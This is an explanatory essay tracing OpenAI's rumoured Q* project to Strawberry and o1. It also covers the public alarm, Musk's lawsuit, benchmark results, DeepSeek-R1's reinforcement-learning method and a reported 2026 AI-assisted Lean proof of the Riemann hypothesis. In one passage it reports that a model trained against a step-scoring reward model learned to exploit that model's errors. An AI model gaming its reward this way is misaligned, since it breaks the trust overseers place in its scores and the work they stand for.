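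Brown accepted that a general version might make inference, the running of a trained model, 1,000 times slower and more expensive. But Lee reported that he also asked how much computing it would be worth buying to get a new cancer drug, or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved. With a thousandfold increase, a one-cent answer would cost ten dollars, which is far too much for a grade-school math problem but very little for such a proof.

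This is the best reason to take seriously a model that needed vast computing resources to solve grade-school problems. If the model used those resources to produce each answer, the problems may have been an easy test of a method that OpenAI meant to use on much harder ones. But Brown was describing a research plan, months before anyone outside the company had heard of Q*.

He also thought the method could be useful in safety research. A company that spent a million dollars on one run might get early warning of what a future model could do cheaply. The video's narrator wondered whether a run like this had frightened OpenAI's researchers, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

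### The alarm

The alarm had some basis in the original reporting, since Reuters' sources said the letter warned of a threat to humanity. But Reuters also added a general remark about superintelligent machines that might decide to destroy humanity, and its sources had not said the letter described that danger. Hetzner ended his article on the same fear. Readers could easily conclude that a model that did school math had already shown signs of that danger.

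On the evening of 23 November, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked on X, "what did Ilya see?" He may have been teasing, since he usually made fun of people who feared AI. Elon Musk replied in earnest a few hours later. He wrote, "Something scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam," and asked what it was (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk warns 'something scared' OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*). Musk also called the news "extremely concerning" and made a pun on the QAnon conspiracy theory, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk tweets 'Q\*Anon' after OpenAI's new Q\* platform teased*.

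In his question, Musk assumed that Sutskever had acted out of fear of a machine. A little evidence supported this at the time. According to *Q\* - Clues to the Puzzle?*, The Information reported that Sutskever had reservations about the technology in the months after the breakthrough, and that in July he set up a team to work on controlling much more capable AI. But when he later explained under oath why he wanted Altman gone, he talked about Altman's honesty. The July date also makes it less likely that Altman meant this breakthrough when he spoke in November of a discovery "in the last couple of weeks".

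On 29 February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco court. In his *Complaint* (2024), he asked the court to rule that Q*, or other models OpenAI was developing, "constitute(s) Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI). The ruling would affect Microsoft, whose license covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and if Q* was AGI, Microsoft had no right to it. Musk also asked for the same ruling on GPT-4, which was already in wide use and which few people would have called AGI.

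The complaint offered no new evidence about Q*. It alleged that Q* had "an even stronger claim to AGI" than GPT-4 and that Altman's firing was partly due to a breakthrough in "realizing AGI". It made both claims "on information and belief", the legal phrase for something a plaintiff thinks is true but doesn't know firsthand. In explaining its grounds, it cited Reuters, described the A* algorithm, and conceded that "it is not clear what Q* is". Another Musk complaint, published by HackerNoon, went further, saying that Q* "may be" a striking example of AGI, while the San Francisco filing said that it "may now or in the future be a part of" one. OpenAI's lawyers called the factual premises of Musk's claims "convoluted—often incoherent", Fortune (2024) reported.

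A video clip added to the alarm in November 2023, when people shared it as proof that Altman had called OpenAI's new model a creature and not just a tool. *Q\* - Clues to the Puzzle?* reported that in the full clip Altman was saying nearly the opposite, that he was glad people had come to see AI as part of their toolbox. Altman drew the same contrast at the summit in San Francisco on 16 November, where he was talking about products already on sale, such as ChatGPT. When people first use them, he said, "it feels much more like a creature than a tool", but they get used to them and notice the limits, according to Mollman (2023), in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*.

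Altman's refusal to discuss Q* with Lex Fridman in March 2024 also fed the speculation. Futurism took it as a sign that OpenAI was withholding a "massive breakthrough in computational reasoning", although Altman had said in the same interview that the company had not yet solved the problem of reasoning.

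## From Q* to Strawberry to o1, and what followed by 2026

On 12 September 2024, ten months after the Q* story, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Journalists often describe o1 as the project first code-named Q* and later Strawberry. The evidence that Strawberry became o1 is very strong. The evidence that Q* became Strawberry is fairly good, but it comes from journalists and their sources, and OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed it. There is much less evidence on whether the model that excited OpenAI's staff in 2023 worked the way o1 does.

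### How the three names connect

The claim that Strawberry used to be Q* comes from Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*, published in July 2024. The article makes the claim in half a sentence without attribution, although it credits most of its other claims to a person familiar with the project or to an internal OpenAI document. One of its two reporters, Anna Tong, had co-written the original Q* article, so the two stories may share sources. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to questions about Strawberry with only a general statement about reasoning.

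Two sources also told Reuters that earlier in 2024 they had watched what OpenAI staff called Q* demonstrations, in which the system answered tricky science and math questions that the models then on sale could not. This claim is much stronger than the original one about grade-school math, and it comes from two people instead of one. But the sources relied on OpenAI staff to identify the system as Q*, and Reuters published no questions or scores.

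OpenAI's later products matched other parts of the July article. The internal document described a plan for Strawberry models to browse the web and carry out "deep research" with the help of a "CUA", or computer-using agent. OpenAI released a computer-using agent in January 2025 and a product called deep research the following month. Reuters evidently had good access to the project, which makes its half-sentence about Q* easier to believe.

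There is little doubt that Strawberry became o1. On the day o1 was released, Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI called the model "Strawberry" internally. Many people assumed the name was a joke about chatbots that miscounted the r's in the word. Noam Brown, one of the o1 researchers, said it was a coincidence, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison saved on his blog: "We just chose a random word." The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital also used both names in its interview with Brown and two colleagues, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*.

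OpenAI's list of contributors to o1 offers some indirect support for a link from Q* through Strawberry to o1. The project's leaders include Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who built Q* according to The Information, and Łukasz Kaiser, who worked on the earlier GPT-Zero project. Ilya Sutskever, who had left the company by then, and Hunter Lightman, lead author of the May 2023 paper on checking solutions step by step, are listed as foundational contributors. This overlap would be surprising if the projects were unrelated, though senior researchers at a small company often work on several projects.

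Later accounts also link Q*, Strawberry and o1 but add little proof. An August 2025 TechCrunch article based on interviews with OpenAI researchers described them as one line of work, but in the reporter's words. Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026) is a podcast interview with Jerry Tworek, who led much of OpenAI's reasoning research and left in January 2026. People sometimes cite it as Tworek's confirmation, but the statement that he "worked on Q* before it was Strawberry before it was o1" comes from the episode description, which the hosts wrote. They were probably right, since they had just talked with him for over an hour, but they were not quoting him. The Decoder's article about the interview, *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, makes the same connection and probably took it from that description.

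Even if all three names refer to one project, it could have changed a lot, because companies keep a code name while they replace the model, the training data and sometimes the whole method. Altman said in March 2024 that OpenAI had not yet solved reasoning, which suggests that some of the important work came after the 2023 demonstration.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the method only in outline. A large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm trains the model to make better use of its chain of thought. The model learns to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one isn't working, an ability that Timothy B. Lee's wedding-seating problem required.

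OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's accuracy on the AIME, the contest for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time computation. Both graphs plot computing power on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies it by the same factor, so each further gain required far more computing power than the one before. A steady trend like this could explain the excitement of 2023, but the graphs show o1 in 2024, and nobody has published a similar one for Q*.

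The AIME results most often quoted from the launch are 13% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's best general model at the time, and 83% for o1. Both come from majority votes. The model answered each problem 64 times, and OpenAI counted its most common answer. Voting helps because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong attempts tend to scatter while right ones agree. Someone who asks a question once gets the result in the middle column:

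| Model | One answer per problem | Majority vote of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The improvement is enormous either way, but customers could not yet use the model in the bottom row. OpenAI released o1-preview that day, which solved a little under half of the problems with one answer each. (In the text of its post, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's average as 12%, which matches neither of the figures in its own table.)

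With 1,000 attempts at each problem, ranked by what OpenAI called "a learned scoring function", o1 reached 93%. Such a function does the same job as the verifiers of 2021, so OpenAI was still using the idea, though o1 scored 74% without it. OpenAI also used selection in programming, when a version of o1 with extra training attempted the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The model scored 213 points when the 50 were chosen carefully from many candidates, and an average of 156 when they were chosen at random. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362 without any selection, which was above the threshold for a gold medal. The model could evidently write many of the right programs, but it needed many tries and a way to recognize a good one.

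o1 scored 94.8% on MATH with one answer per problem. In May 2023, OpenAI's best verifier had reached 78.2% by choosing among many solutions to each problem. By September 2024, OpenAI wrote, leading models did so well on MATH and GSM8K, which tests the grade-school level of math in the Q* story, that neither test was still useful for comparing them.

OpenAI did not disclose what earned a reward in o1's training, whether anything judged individual steps, or whether the model had learned from a search through many branches. Those details would settle most of the 2023 guesses about Q*. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-written summary instead, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

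Outsiders therefore had to infer the method. *o1 a technical primer* compares four hypotheses and concludes that o1 searches within its chain of thought rather than running an explicit search algorithm. On this account, reinforcement learning taught the model to try an idea, notice when it fails and go back. The primer calls this the simplest way to add search to a language model. The explanation fits OpenAI's description, which is too short to rule out the alternatives.

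### A similar method, published by DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1, and explained how it had trained it in the paper *DeepSeek-R1*. The most informative experiment was a preliminary version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a language model that had learned only to predict text, and trained it with no human-written solutions:

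1. The model received a problem whose answer a computer could check, such as a math question with a numerical answer.
2. It wrote a group of different solutions, each with a chain of thought followed by a final answer.
3. A simple program gave each solution a reward for a correct final answer, and another for keeping to the required format.
4. Training made the solutions that had scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

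The size of each adjustment depends on how unusual the success was. If solution *i* earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times, and the 4 right solutions score 1 while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The model gets no feedback on individual steps, but over many problems, behaviors that tend to lead to right answers, such as rechecking a calculation, become more common.

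DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose during training from 15.6% to 71.0% with one answer per problem, close to o1's 74.4%. Taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised the score to 86.7%. Its solutions grew from hundreds of words to thousands without anyone asking for longer ones, and it began to stop and reconsider its approach. The solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added a small set of readable examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

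The paper also describes two approaches that did not work for DeepSeek. The first was to reward individual steps, as OpenAI's 2023 research had suggested. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one is correct. A model trained to earn high scores from a step-scoring model also learned to exploit that model's errors. The second was a tree search like AlphaGo's. A Go position allows a few hundred moves at most, but a text can continue in far more ways. When DeepSeek limited the branches, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions, and training a model to judge partial solutions reliably was difficult.

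### What this means for the guesses of 2023

The guess that has held up best is that OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning and letting it compute longer for each answer. OpenAI has said that o1 works this way, and DeepSeek showed that this approach is enough to come close to o1's scores. The idea that Q* learned from its own output also looks more plausible now. In July 2024, one of Reuters' sources compared Strawberry to a 2022 Stanford method called the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, in which a model writes solutions, trains on those that reach the right answer, and repeats. Noah Goodman, one of STaR's inventors, told Reuters that such a method could in theory take language models beyond human intelligence, though he knew nothing about Strawberry.

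The more elaborate theories about Q* have held up less well. DeepSeek's results show that a reasoning model needs neither Nathan Lambert's tree of scored steps nor the A* search that others had inferred from the project's name. For problems with a known answer, checking the model's answer was enough, which weakens Lee's view that a language model would need an automatic way to check its reasoning. Verifiers were still useful for choosing among finished attempts, as OpenAI did with o1.

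DeepSeek's method also suggests a practical reason for testing a reasoning system on easy problems. If every attempt in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of getting it right at least once in 16 attempts. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the chance is over 99%. So researchers with a small or weak model would have to start with problems it could sometimes solve, and in 2023 those might well have been grade-school ones. This is speculation, but it would explain why a modest score caused excitement.

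None of this proves what Q* was. DeepSeek is a different company, published its paper fourteen months after the Q* reports, and started from a stronger base model than most available in 2023. Its researchers wrote that their failures with step-level rewards and tree search did not mean these methods could never work. OpenAI may have tried both in 2023, and even been excited by them, before settling on something simpler.

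Tworek's recollections make it more plausible that someone at OpenAI saw a path to AGI in this research, as the original story reported. According to The Decoder, he said in the interview that he had once thought larger-scale reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI. He now thinks it is less powerful than he believed, and that AI also needs to learn continuously and perceive more than text, though he still expects AGI by 2029. The Decoder did not say when he held the more optimistic view, so it may date from after 2023.

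### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI was aiming at much harder mathematics before Q* became publicly known. In Sequoia Capital's conversation *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the firm's Sonya Huang recalled that when Altman pitched OpenAI to Sequoia in 2021, his slides mentioned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students. The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that Brown had asked him in his first week when a model would win IMO gold. Wei thought it very unlikely to happen in 2025.

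In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad under the contest's time limits and without internet access. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Three former medalists graded its work for OpenAI. Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own system, whose answers the contest's official graders had marked. Wei told Scientific American that he worked on a team called MathGen, a name Reuters had mentioned in 2023, and that the team had decided to try for the medal only a few months before the contest.

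An Olympiad problem asks for a proof, which can run to several pages, so there is no final number for a program to check. It also takes much longer. When Wei announced the result, he estimated how long top human solvers need for a typical problem in each of the tests that AI researchers had used:

| Test | Time per problem |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | About 6 seconds |
| MATH | About 1 minute |
| AIME | About 10 minutes |
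| IMO | About 100 minutes |

By this measure, language models went from grade-school problems to problems about a thousand times longer in the four years after OpenAI published GSM8K.

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture Brown had used three years earlier as an example of an answer worth a very large computing bill. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, posted a statement on his website: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Claude is Anthropic's language model. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September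 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step, instead of publishing an ordinary paper. It ran to about 17 million lines. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified that it was correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and not a similar-looking one. Several separately written programs had checked the proof itself, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

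This is the automatic check on reasoning that Lee had found missing in 2023. It is far stricter than comparing a final answer with an answer key, but it doesn't make a proof understandable. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he had run his own checks and found no errors. He also began a guide for human readers, with help from several AI models. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove, some taken from the Lean code.

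Gary Marcus had compared Q* to OpenAI's robot hand, a breakthrough that led nowhere. If o1 did grow out of Q*, the comparison was wrong for mathematics. But the Riemann proof is poor evidence about Q*, because Anthropic trained Claude independently and nothing published by Alpöge or the people who checked his proof traces it to OpenAI's 2023 work.
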